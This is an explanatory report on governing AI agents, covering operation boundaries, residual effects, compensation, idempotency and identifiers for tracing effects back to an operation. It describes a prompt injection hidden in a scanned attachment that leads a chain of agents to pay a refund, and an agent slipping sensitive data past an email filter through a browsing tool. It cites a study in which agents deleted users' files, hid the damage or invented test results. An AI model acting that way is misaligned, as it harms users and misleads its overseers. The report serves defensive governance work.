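# Where an AI operation ends: which effects of an agent's actions an organisation still answers for

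## What is an AI operation, and what boundaries does it have?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies and public bodies use agents for coding, customer service, purchasing and record-keeping. The effects of an agent's work can outlast the work itself, as when other systems copy a record it changed, an order renews every month or a supplier acts on an email. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, as distinct from the developer that built the model or product. The deployer has to decide which of these effects it still answers for, how to find them and when to stop looking. This is difficult largely because an agent's work has several boundaries, which seldom coincide.

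### Agents, tool calls and workflows

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a program around the model supplies instructions, a memory of earlier steps and a list of tools, such as a database query, an email account or a payment service. The model's output can then include a tool call, which is a request to use one of these tools. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input, and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete or a limit stops it.

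The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that definitions differ on borderline cases, but it offers two useful terms. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can choose how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. An agent that can only read a database has a small action-space even if nobody supervises it.

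*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the steps an agent takes on one run an execution path: a sequence of model calls, tool calls and delegations to other agents, each with an input and an output. Older automation calls a fixed series of programs, but an agent's path takes shape while it runs, and two runs of the same task may differ. The paper, two of whose authors work at a vendor, reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Nobody can therefore list all of an agent's effects from its design. Below, a workflow means the sequence of steps carried out for one task, from the request to the last planned step.

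Many workflows involve more than one agent. A supervising agent may call specialist agents (sub-agents) much as it calls tools, or agents may work in a line, each passing its output to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of the second arrangement going wrong. A state revenue department runs an intake agent, a second agent that drafts responses and a third that can issue refunds of up to 5,000 rupees where the rules allow. A citizen's scanned attachment contains a hidden notice that the case is settled and an instruction to issue a refund, in text that the model can read but that is invisible on the image. The intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The drafting agent treats the summary as part of the file and asks the third agent to pay. No component has malfunctioned, and a manager who reviewed each agent separately would probably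 find three ordinary runs, because the fault is visible only to someone who reviews them as one piece of work.

### A working definition

"AI operation" has no standard definition, and related sources use "operation" in conflicting ways. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) uses it to mean a single action by an agent. The New Zealand business ministry's *Artificial Intelligence glossary*, following the OECD, lists "operation and monitoring" as a whole phase in an AI system's life.

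This report's working definition falls between them. An operation is the workflow and everything done under its authority, including delegated and scheduled work. The department's three agents therefore belong to one operation, as does a monthly job that an agent schedules on a Tuesday to start in November. An action that the agent takes without permission is also part of the operation, since it is a step in the workflow whether or not anyone approved it.

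An organisation can choose the operation as its governance unit, meaning the thing it authorises, logs, reviews and assigns to an owner. Other units are common. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, for example, refers to people responsible for the operation, control or termination of "each AI system". A whole system is easy to assign to someone, but it mixes months of unrelated tasks. A single action is easy to log but often too small to judge. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a database read is innocuous on its own but may be a leak when followed by an email to an outsider.

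### An example: the purchasing agent

In an invented example, a wholesaler's purchasing manager asks an agent to update the supplier data for the coming quarter. The agent edits 10,000 supplier records, sets up a standing order, emails suppliers about the changes and publishes a catalogue file that partner firms download. It finishes the same afternoon, and the log marks the task as complete. The company logs every change to its records and reviews new orders, but it has no rule about published files.

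The changed records, the order, the sent emails and the file on the server are immediate effects. Downstream effects are changes in another system, person or organisation that the agent's actions helped to cause. For example, the company's payment system may import the new supplier details overnight, and the standing order will bring a delivery and an invoice each month. A supplier may plan production around the email, and a partner may load the catalogue into its own web shop, where customers see the prices.

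Most of these are also residual effects, meaning effects that still exist, or can still arise, after the workflow has ended. A delivery due in three months counts, even though no goods have moved yet. Effects count whether or not the records, prices and emails are correct.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. The OECD, in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, calls them "closely related yet different" and warns that their meanings vary across cultures and languages. Here, being responsible for something means that it is yours to look after and, if need be, to put right. Accountability is the duty to answer to someone entitled to ask, by explaining and justifying what was done. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty.

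The purchasing manager is responsible for the accuracy of the supplier records. She is accountable to the auditor who wants to know why 10,000 of them changed in one afternoon. The wholesaler may be liable to a supplier who lost money by relying on a mistaken email. Any of these can hold without the others. Explaining the mistake fully and honestly does not remove the wholesaler's liability, and an auditor can demand an explanation even when nobody has a legal claim.

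This account of accountability is close to one that the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in 2007, which *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. His account is one of many. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions.

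Even with a definition, it can be unclear who the actor is. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents, asks whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered it or the organisation that deployed it, and leaves the question open. The wholesaler's case is simpler because all three are within one company. Which effects that company should answer for is easier to consider once the boundaries of the work are clear, so this report returns to that question later.

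### Five boundaries

| Boundary | What it marks | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The moment of the last planned step | The same afternoon |
| Authority | What the agent had permission to do | What the manager's request and the agent's tool permissions allowed |
| Control | What the organisation can still change or stop by itself | Its own records and the file on its server, but not sent emails or downloaded copies |
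| Coverage | What the organisation's rules, logs and reviews take in | Record changes and new orders, but not the published file |
| Consequence | How far the effects reach | Suppliers, partners, partners' customers and possibly further |

The workflow boundary is the easiest to observe because software records it, so people tend to use it in place of the other boundaries. A "completed" entry gives the time of the last planned step, but not whether scheduled work continues after that or whether the company could still reverse any of the effects.

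Authority can expire before the workflow ends. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* describes a failure called stale authorization, in which a system acts on a permission after the circumstances that justified it have changed. For example, if the manager approves the standing order while her budget has room for it, and another purchase uses up the money before the agent places the order, her approval is no longer sound. Authority can also outlast the workflow, as it does with the standing order.

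A series of actions can be prohibited even if each step is permitted. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial institution whose advisory agent and trading agent must not share information about pending deals. The advisory agent reads deal data, then delegates a task to the trading agent, which returns an answer containing related information. Together the agents have breached the information barrier, although neither has broken its own rules.

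### Control, and the evidence needed to answer

Control over effects can be separate from control over evidence. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) develops a theory of control over evidence for agentic orchestrators, which are AI systems that interpret a request, pick outside services and combine their results. It distinguishes the interface boundary, where users start tasks and the system routes work, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review and sign-off take place. An orchestrator makes the interface easy to move, but the accountability boundary may stay where it is, because an output that someone has to defend later depends on "accountability assets" such as evidence trails, review procedures and sign-off rights.

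Their theory depends on two variables. Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether an output is correct and fit to rely on. Responsibility transferability is the degree to which the duty to stand behind the output can pass to another party, for instance by warranty or insurance. When verification cost is low and responsibility can be transferred, they expect firms to buy the capability as a component. If either condition fails, they expect the accountable organisation to keep the accountability boundary in-house. In mixed cases, the work is divided. In purchasing, for example, a company can buy in a supplier's risk score, check it against the inputs and hold the provider to a service agreement, while named people and committees still approve the supplier.

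In a supplement to the paper, Hydari and Muzaffar separate two ideas that the main text partly merges. Formal accountability concerns who is responsible after the fact, whether by law, contract, professional duty or reputation. The accountability boundary concerns who controls the assets and processes that make an output defensible. In their example, an audit firm lets an orchestrator handle its client workflow. The orchestrator collects the request, selects which evidence to send, stores the history, presents the conclusion and logs the client's acceptance. The firm still takes the blame if the conclusion fails, but it no longer holds the full record it would need to defend the work. Similarly, if an outside provider held the agent's logs, the wholesaler would answer for the 10,000 changes without being able to explain them. Hydari and Muzaffar propose letting the orchestrator start the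 work and collect the result while the accountable firm keeps the evidence, the review and the sign-off.

They also describe a problem that builds up inside the deployer, which they call rule debt. If the manager prompts the agent to prefer suppliers who deliver within five days, the company has in effect acquired a purchasing rule with no owner, version history or test record. Somebody eventually has to find such rules and reconcile them with official policy.

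The theory is conceptual, and the authors say their six illustrations, which they chose for contrast, are not tests. Their predictions about which firms will keep which functions may turn out wrong, particularly if, as the authors expect, certification and insurance make responsibility easier to transfer. The distinction between being answerable and being able to answer does not depend on those predictions.

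### Coverage: what a system can do and what its rules reach

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) presents a theory of the coverage boundary. It observes that every system that acts on the world has an expressiveness boundary, which encloses everything it can do, and a governance boundary, which encloses everything its rules and checks cover. Different teams usually set the two at different times, so they diverge. Where the boundaries overlap, capabilities are governed. Outside the overlap are ungoverned capabilities, which carry the risk, and rules about things the system cannot do, which McCann calls theater.

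His example is an agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing. A content filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information, but the agent retrieves sensitive data from the database, encodes it in a web address and passes it to the browsing tool, which the filter does not monitor. The filter also checks for credit card numbers in email subject lines, although the agent has no access to card data. The wholesaler has an ungoverned region too, since its agent can publish files and no rule covers publication.

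McCann argues that adding more filters cannot guarantee that the gap is closed. He relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as compliance with a policy. He proposes instead to remove the program's power to act. The program may only issue a structured request describing the action it wants, and a single gate checks each request and then performs or refuses it. A computer can always decide whether a request carries the required permission. If every action has to pass the gate, the two boundaries coincide, which he calls coterminous governance.

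The theorem does not fully support the paper's strongest claims. It rules out a perfect test for all programs, but it does not establish that a particular agent with four tools has a gap, and McCann accepts that restricted systems may be decidable. He also calculates that a monitor covering 99% of pathways has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 actions and is nearly certain to miss at least one of 1,000, but this assumes that the actions are independent. The wholesaler's 10,000 record updates all take the same route, so a monitor would catch either all of them or none.

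Even with full coverage, a gate that permits database reads and web requests will allow the data leak McCann describes unless someone has written a policy that covers the two in combination. He says his approach enforces bad policies as strictly as good ones. He works at Mashin, a vendor. The approach also requires building a system around the gate from the start, which most existing agent frameworks do not do.

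The main limit of McCann's account for this question is that he uses "effects" to mean the system's own actions, such as a database write or a sent message. The purchasing agent's request to publish the catalogue would pass through his gate. When a partner downloads the file the next morning, the agent makes no request, so nothing reaches the gate. A company could therefore make its two boundaries match exactly and still have no record of where its prices went.

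## What remains after an agent's workflow ends?

The downloaded catalogue is one of many things that can remain after the purchasing agent's afternoon of work. Some are live work, meaning anything that can still act under the operation's authority, such as the standing order. The rest are effects already in place, such as the edited records and sent emails. The wholesaler can stop live work if it knows where to look, but once a supplier has read an email, the most the wholesaler can do is send another.

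### Work that is still live

Whether an agent's computer process is running does not reliably show whether the agent's work is over. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, point out that an agent may sit idle for days between bursts of activity, and that its process may restart or move to another machine while the agent keeps its identity. A process can also exit and leave something else running. At least six kinds of item can stay live.

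| Item | How it outlasts the workflow | What a shutdown has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | The supervising agent returns its answer while a specialist agent is still working | Whether every sub-agent has ended, including any that other sub-agents started |
| Background processes | A server or script that the agent launched keeps running after its session closes | Which processes the workflow started, and whether anyone still needs them |
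| Scheduled jobs | A scheduler, often in another system, starts the job later | Which jobs the agent created, who owns each one and when it ends |
| Credentials | A token (a digital key to a service) works until it expires or someone revokes it | Which tokens the agent received or created, and whether the services now refuse them |
| Pending tool calls | A remote service has accepted a request but has not yet acted on it | Whether each call succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome |
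| Saved memory | A later run reads a note, preference or procedure that the agent stored | What the agent stored, and which later runs can act on it |

An operating system can list its running processes, and a scheduler can list its jobs. Linking a process or job to a particular operation requires identifiers and logs, which the next section covers. Pending calls, credentials and saved memory are harder to check.

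Sharma and Shah propose an agent operating system, a layer of software that would manage agents much as an ordinary operating system manages programs. When an agent terminates, the system should cancel its tool requests in progress, revoke its tokens, close its sessions and save a final audit record. If it cannot cancel a call, it should record compensating actions or a limited plan for putting things right, so that external effects do not go unmanaged. These rules are sensible, but Sharma and Shah have not tested the design, and their termination examples leave out scheduled jobs and saved memory.

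Revoking every token can also be a mistake, since some work is supposed to continue. If the standing order runs on the agent's own token, revoking the token will stop November's delivery, but keeping it will leave all of the agent's permissions in force for the sake of one order. The wholesaler would do better to give the order its own credential, which permits only that order and expires with it.

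Cancelling a pending call can be hard because the agent and its operators may be unable to tell whether the call has taken effect. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. Suppose the purchasing agent asks an ordering service to place an order and the connection times out. The request may have failed, the order may exist, or the service may still be processing it. Checking and finding no order does not settle the matter, because the request may still be waiting in the service's queue. The wholesaler can rule out a late order only if the service confirms that the attempt is finished, or guarantees a maximum time for acting on the requests it accepts. Zhu and colleagues call this guarantee a commit bound. If the service checks permission only when it accepts a request, revoking the agent's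 token after that point will not stop the order.

Zhu and colleagues ran 37 simulated cases to see how often recovery could end in certified completion, meaning that the available evidence showed the task was safely done and nothing pending could change the result. A planning program and three alternative strategies each achieved this in 28 cases. When language models chose the actions, they did so in 9 of 58 cases with the evidence alone and in 30 of 58 when they also had a planner's advice. Results would probably be worse in real deployments, because the simulation gave the planner every possible outcome and delay. A shutdown process therefore needs a way to record an outcome as unknown and hand it to a person. Otherwise, a call wrongly marked as failed may lead to a second order, or one wrongly marked as done may leave the wholesaler with no order.

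Credentials and memory stay usable after the reason for them has gone. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey research on agents whose behaviour depends on information stored in earlier sessions. Of the 435 works they coded, 269 cover retrieving stored information and 200 cover writing it, but only 66 cover forgetting it and 27 cover rollback, which here means repairing the decisions that a bad record caused. Only 72 address authority, or what permits a stored item to influence an action. They found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change. They also found almost no work on expiring a token once the consent behind it lapses, or on recording which credential allowed which external effect.

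The survey counts research papers and presents its collection as a scoped map rather than a full census, so its figures do not measure how companies' products behave. Ordinary login systems have been able to expire and revoke tokens for many years, but they usually go by elapsed time, so they will accept a 90-day token for 90 days even if the workflow that needed it took an afternoon.

Scheduled jobs can also act on stale authorisation, after a longer delay than in the case described earlier. Ding and colleagues note that an action authorised last week may no longer be permitted today. A job that checks the purchasing manager's budget each time it runs is safer than one that relies on the approval she gave when the agent created the job.

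Saved memory counts as live because a later run can act on it. The survey describes a pattern in which a stored preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until it works as permission to skip confirming a purchase. The wholesaler's agent might similarly store a note that the manager prefers five-day delivery, and next quarter's run might drop a slower supplier because of it. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may already have summarised it, indexed it for search or shared it with another agent, and someone has to delete those copies too. Researchers have also yet to resolve a conflict between deletion and auditing. A log that nobody can alter helps an auditor reconstruct what happened, but it also preserves information that someone has asked the company to erase.

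### Effects already in place

Once an effect is in place, the wholesaler needs to know how it spreads, because this determines who has received it and whether the wholesaler can reach them.

Records that the agent changed may be copied elsewhere. The payment system imports the supplier details overnight, and a colleague may export them to a spreadsheet. If the agent entered a wrong bank account number, correcting the original record will also correct the payment system at the next import, as long as the import overwrites old values. It will not correct the spreadsheet or recover a payment made before that import. The wholesaler set up most of these connections itself, so it can at least list the systems that receive its records.

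Orders and emails affect the decisions other people make. A supplier who reads that the wholesaler will need twice the usual quantity may buy materials, hire staff or turn away another customer. The wholesaler can see the message it sent but not the plans the supplier based on it, and the effect grows with time. If the wholesaler corrects the message the same afternoon, the supplier may lose nothing, but three weeks later it may be left with a warehouse of unwanted stock. The wholesaler does know who received the email, though, and can write to them again.

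Anyone with the address can download a published item such as the catalogue file, and a server log may record the download but not what the person did with the file. Taking the file down stops further downloads from the wholesaler's server but not from anyone who has republished it. The 2026 incidents covered in a later section include published items of this kind.

People can use and pass on disclosed information even if they keep no copy of it. If the catalogue includes a supplier's confidential prices, a competitor who reads them can use them in its next negotiation. Disclosure is also easy to miss. It leaves the wholesaler's own records unchanged, so comparing the files before and after the workflow will not reveal it. The wholesaler can make a leaked password worthless by cancelling it, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked price or somebody's medical history.

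### New tools and permissions

Some actions change nothing outside the organisation but increase what an agent can do later. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, call a direct change to the outside world a first-order effect and a change in future reach a second-order effect. In their example, an agent installs a payment connector and attaches a credential for deploying software, but makes no outside call. Someone who tracked only external actions would miss that the agent can now move money and release software.

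They describe two types of second-order effect. A structural expansion changes the system's tools, its permissions, its running agents or the connections between those agents. A policy expansion changes the rules so that the system can do more with what it already has. They define policy expansion using the system's reach, R(s), which is the set of all sequences of external actions, up to a fixed number of steps, that the system has some chance of carrying out from state s under the rules in force. A rule change that takes the system from state s to state s′ and leaves everything else as it was is a policy expansion if R(s) ⊊ R(s′), meaning that every sequence that was possible before is still possible and at least one new sequence is possible too. For instance, if the wholesaler's agent has a payment tool but a rule forbids it to pay anyone, lifting the rule adds sequences such as "send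 an email, then make a payment".

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that an organisation should treat every second-order effect as seriously as an external action. Each one should pass through a gate that the agent cannot bypass, and the system should record the decision in the same step as the change. The gate resembles McCann's, but they apply it explicitly to growth in what the agent could do in future. They reason that a company that reviews only external actions can appear compliant while its agents' permissions keep growing.

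The paper's definitions are very broad. Any difference in tools or permissions counts as a structural expansion, so removing a tool counts, and so would revoking a token at shutdown. The paper acknowledges that the definitions will catch harmless changes and leaves it to organisations to filter them out. It also acknowledges that exact reach may be impossible to compute, and that its guarantees fail if the list of external channels is incomplete. It presents a formal theory, without data from real deployments.

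The number of changes to review may be the largest practical obstacle. The paper models review as a queue whose backlog grows whenever changes arrive faster than people can check them. If agents make 12 such changes a day and reviewers can handle 10, the backlog after 30 days is 60. Comparing the agent's tools, permissions and rules at shutdown with those it had at the start would take less work, and would reveal a new payment connector even if the agent had never used it.

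### Rollback and compensating actions

Undoing an agent's work can mean rollback or a compensating action. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. A compensating action is a new action that offsets the original one, such as a refund or a correction notice.

In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what the state description includes. If it includes only the supplier record, changing a bank account number is reversible, since someone can change it back. If it also includes the payment system, which has imported the number and sent money to it, changing the number back does not restore the initial state.

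Databases make rollback possible by keeping unfinished work separate. A transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect. Until it commits, other users normally cannot rely on the changes, and the database can discard them. This works badly for a task that takes hours, because the database may have to lock the records throughout. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks the long transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. If the small transactions are T1, T2, T3 and T4, and T4 fails, the system runs the compensations C3, C2 and C1, in that order.

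The drawback is that each small transaction commits immediately, so other people and programs can use its results before the saga has finished. Suppose the purchasing agent's saga edits the records, places the standing order and sends the emails, but fails to publish the catalogue. The system will send correction emails, cancel the order and restore the old records. It will do nothing about a payment that another program has already made based on the edited records.

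*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. The system keeps the inputs, outputs and context of every step and uses them to compensate for an operation that fails. When a whole workflow fails, it runs several compensations in an order that respects the dependencies between steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises this approach because it relies on a language model to choose the compensating operation and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. This matters most where compensation is itself risky, because a mistake such as issuing the wrong refund creates a second effect to deal with.

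Designers disagree about whether permission to act includes permission to compensate. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that authorises an action also authorises its compensation if the condition for the action no longer holds. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer in which agents run, treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. Automatic permission is quicker and suits an order that the agent can cancel within minutes. Separate permission seems better once the workflow has ended, because by then the agent's tokens should be gone and the compensation may be expensive.

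Compensation can also time out and leave a second unknown outcome, as Zhu and colleagues point out. It can interfere with other work too, since restoring the old records may disrupt orders that another agent has placed using the edited ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* therefore sorts actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the non-compensable ones. For the wholesaler, most effects would be partially compensable.

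| Effect | Compensating action | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bank details in a supplier record | Correct the record and rerun the import | Payments already sent to the wrong account |
| Unwanted standing order | Cancel it and pay any fee | Materials the supplier has bought and sales it has turned down |
| Email with a mistaken delivery date | Send a correction | Decisions the supplier made before the correction arrived |
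| Published catalogue with wrong prices | Withdraw the file and publish a new one | Copies in other hands, and prices customers have already seen |
| Disclosed confidential prices | Ask recipients to delete them | The recipients' knowledge of the prices |
| Leftover permission | Revoke it | Anything that an agent did with it in the meantime |

### Why a retry can repeat an effect

Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state, so that a workflow can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but does not change anything outside it. If the purchasing agent paid an invoice after the last checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

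*Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains why changing the order of events does not solve this. If the program makes the payment before saving its progress, a crash between the two leads to a second payment. If it saves the invoice as paid first, a crash before the payment means that the supplier never receives the money.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the program attaches to a request so that a service receiving the same key twice carries out the request only once. This works for ordinary programs because a retry sends the same request. But a language model writes its request again after a restore and may generate a new key, so the service treats the retry as a new payment. In a small test with one model and a simulated bank, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, found that restored agents duplicated a payment in all 10 trials, compared with none of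 10 without a restore. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect exactly once.

Ordinary software, rather than the model, can create the key and store it outside the checkpoint before the request goes out. Even then, the service may accept the key only for a limited period, and Zhu and colleagues warn that an expired key does not justify a retry. *Agent libOS* does not claim to provide exactly-once execution or automatic compensation, but it records evidence that can help people reconcile accounts afterwards. So after any restore, the wholesaler has to compare the agent's log with the bank's records, because the bank may have recorded two payments where the log contains only one.

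### How often people recover: evidence from damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, offer some evidence on how reversible agents' mistakes are. They collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing the files on a user's computer, excluding duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, supplied 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 agent products, mostly coding assistants. The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analysed the consequences of the first two groups, 207 reports in all.

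Where the report made clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%, such as work the user had not yet saved to version control. Another 29% took substantial effort to recover, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to recover. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets, so checking that folder alone would have missed it.

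The study also gives a reason to distrust an agent's report that a task is complete. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware.

These percentages come from published complaints and demonstrations, so a company cannot use them to estimate how often its own agents will cause permanent damage. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a mistake they fixed in a minute, which probably raises the share of unrecoverable cases. They also cannot report harm they never noticed, which probably raises the share noticed immediately. The percentages exclude reports in which the answer was unknown. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all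 290, and reviewed its output. Still, files on a user's own computer ought to be relatively easy to restore, since the user controls the machine and needs nobody else's cooperation. The study does not cover effects that have reached other organisations.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system, YoloFS, that makes more of these mistakes reversible. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area, where the agent can inspect and undo them, until the user commits them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. In 8 tasks, the agent noticed the damage and restored the files. In the other 3, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder, it accepted the changes as normal, but they remained in the staging area, where a user could reject them.

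The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, and it is uncertain whether a user would spot the bad changes among thousands of staged ones. The researchers' own data give reason to doubt it, since weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking. Staging would still suit the wholesaler's record edits and catalogue file, which can wait for the manager's review. Staging cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can pause an agent that tries to open a file and ask the user for permission.

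## How can a later effect be traced back to an operation?

Before the wholesaler can correct an effect or compensate for it, someone has to find it and connect it to the operation that helped to cause it. This is easy on the afternoon when the agent runs, but harder the following Monday, when a supplier phones to ask why it has not been paid and nobody thinks of the agent. Software can preserve the connection if each system that handles the work stores a shared identifier. But identifiers tend to get lost at predictable points, and even a complete record does not show that the operation caused the effect.

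### Passing an identifier along

When the purchasing manager's request arrives, the software that runs the agent creates a unique operation identifier, such as OP-317, and saves it with her name, the time and the text of the request. Ordinary software should do this rather than the language model, for the same reason as with idempotency keys.

The software then attaches the identifier to every tool call. For example, the agent's request to change a record in the supplier database includes OP-317 as well as the new value.

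The database has to store the identifier with the change. Developers can easily leave this step out, because the update works without it. But the request ends within a fraction of a second, and if the database has not saved the identifier by then, nobody can use it the next day to trace the change.

If the purchasing agent hands the emails to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's calls should also carry OP-317, along with the sub-agent's name and a reference to the call that started it. Scheduled jobs should store the identifier in their settings, because the standing order will run in November, long after the manager's request has ended.

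### One supplier record in four systems

Suppose the agent updates the bank account number in record 4471, which belongs to a packaging supplier, and enters the wrong number. The payment system imports the record overnight and pays an invoice on Friday. If every system is set up well, their logs contain these entries:

| System | Log entry | Identifiers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Tuesday 14:05: purchasing agent, acting for the purchasing manager, calls the update tool on record 4471 | OP-317, trace A |
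| Supplier database | Tuesday 14:05: record 4471 changes from version 6 to version 7; account ending 15 becomes account ending 82 | OP-317, trace A |
| Payment system | Wednesday 02:00: nightly import loads record 4471, version 7 | OP-317, trace B |
| Payment system | Friday 10:30: payment of £6,200 to the account in record 4471, version 7 | PAY-5520, trace C |
| Bank | Friday 10:31: £6,200 sent to account ending 82 | PAY-5520 |

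When the supplier phones, an accountant can start from the bank's entry and work backwards. The payment reference, PAY-5520, leads to the payment system, which used version 7 of the record. That version leads to operation OP-317, which leads to the manager's request. The bank never received the operation identifier and does not need it, because the payment system can match its payment reference to the record.

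A trace is the linked record of one request as it passes through several systems. The nightly import starts a new trace because a schedule triggers it, not the agent. The only link between traces A and B is OP-317, which the import copied along with the supplier's details. If it had copied only the name, address and account number, the two traces would have had no direct link.

After finding one wrong number, the accountant can also search forwards by listing the other 9,999 records that OP-317 changed and checking which of them the company has since used for payments. This lets her find mistakes before anyone complains about them.

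### Standards for tracing requests

Engineers have long used distributed tracing, which follows a request through many systems, to find faults and delays. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, provides a common format. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header called traceparent that one system sends to the next with each web request. One of its examples is:

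`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two characters of the header give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace-id, which stays the same throughout the trace. The 16 after that are the parent-id, which identifies the step that made the request. The final two are flags, and here they indicate that the caller may have recorded the step. A system that takes part in the trace keeps the trace-id, replaces the parent-id with its own step's identifier and passes the header on. Someone can later join each step to its parent and rebuild the whole sequence.

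A trace-id cannot replace an operation identifier, because one operation may produce many traces, as in the purchasing example. A second W3C specification, Baggage, defines how to send extra properties along with a request, and OP-317 could be one of them. When the W3C renewed the responsible group's mandate in August 2025, Baggage was still a Candidate Recommendation, a late draft stage, with completion expected in the second quarter of 2026 (W3C, *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter*, 2025).

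OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common software and formats for collecting traces. It records each step as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and a link to its parent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for agent steps, such as "invoke_agent" for starting an agent and "execute_tool" for a tool call. It also defines fields for the conversation and for the agent's identifier, name and version. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, advises that the calling agent record the handover and that each agent then log its own steps under its own name. If the purchasing agent and its email sub-agent shared a name, a reader could not tell which one had written to a supplier.

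These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reported in May that they had "Development" status and that every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 had changed them. Version 1.41 was the first to include a span for a whole workflow. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, version 1.42.0 moved the definitions to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, confirms this. TrueFoundry also warns that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. The wholesaler should therefore record which version each log follows, or an investigator may later misread it.

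### Provenance records

Tracing follows a request through the actions it caused, while provenance records where a piece of data came from. Provenance is more useful when the organisation learns of the effect first, for example when the supplier phones about a payment.

The W3C published a standard vocabulary for provenance, PROV, in 2013. It describes entities (such as a file or a version of a record), activities that use or produce entities, and agents that bear some responsibility for activities. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or a program. In the purchasing example, version 7 of record 4471 is an entity, and the update that generated it is an activity associated with the purchasing agent, which acted on behalf of the manager. The payment instruction is another entity, derived from version 7. These statements connect the payment to the manager even though the two belong to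 different traces.

PROV predates language-model agents and has no specific terms for prompts or tool calls. PROV-AGENT, a research proposal from 2025, extends it to cover them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a broader record called decision–action lineage. The record runs from source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect and any feedback, with one entry for each handoff between agents. In the revenue department's refund case, such a record would show that the instruction to pay entered the file through the intake agent's summary.

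Provenance has to be specific enough to distinguish one source from another. If the payment system records only that its data came from the supplier database, the accountant knows which system to look in but not which of its many changes matters. Storing the record number and version solves this, but requires keeping old versions or a list of changes.

### Identity and authority across a chain of agents

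To establish who sent a request, the receiving system needs a credential it can check. An operation identifier such as OP-317 is not enough, because any program can copy it into a header. W3C warns that attackers can forge trace identifiers too.

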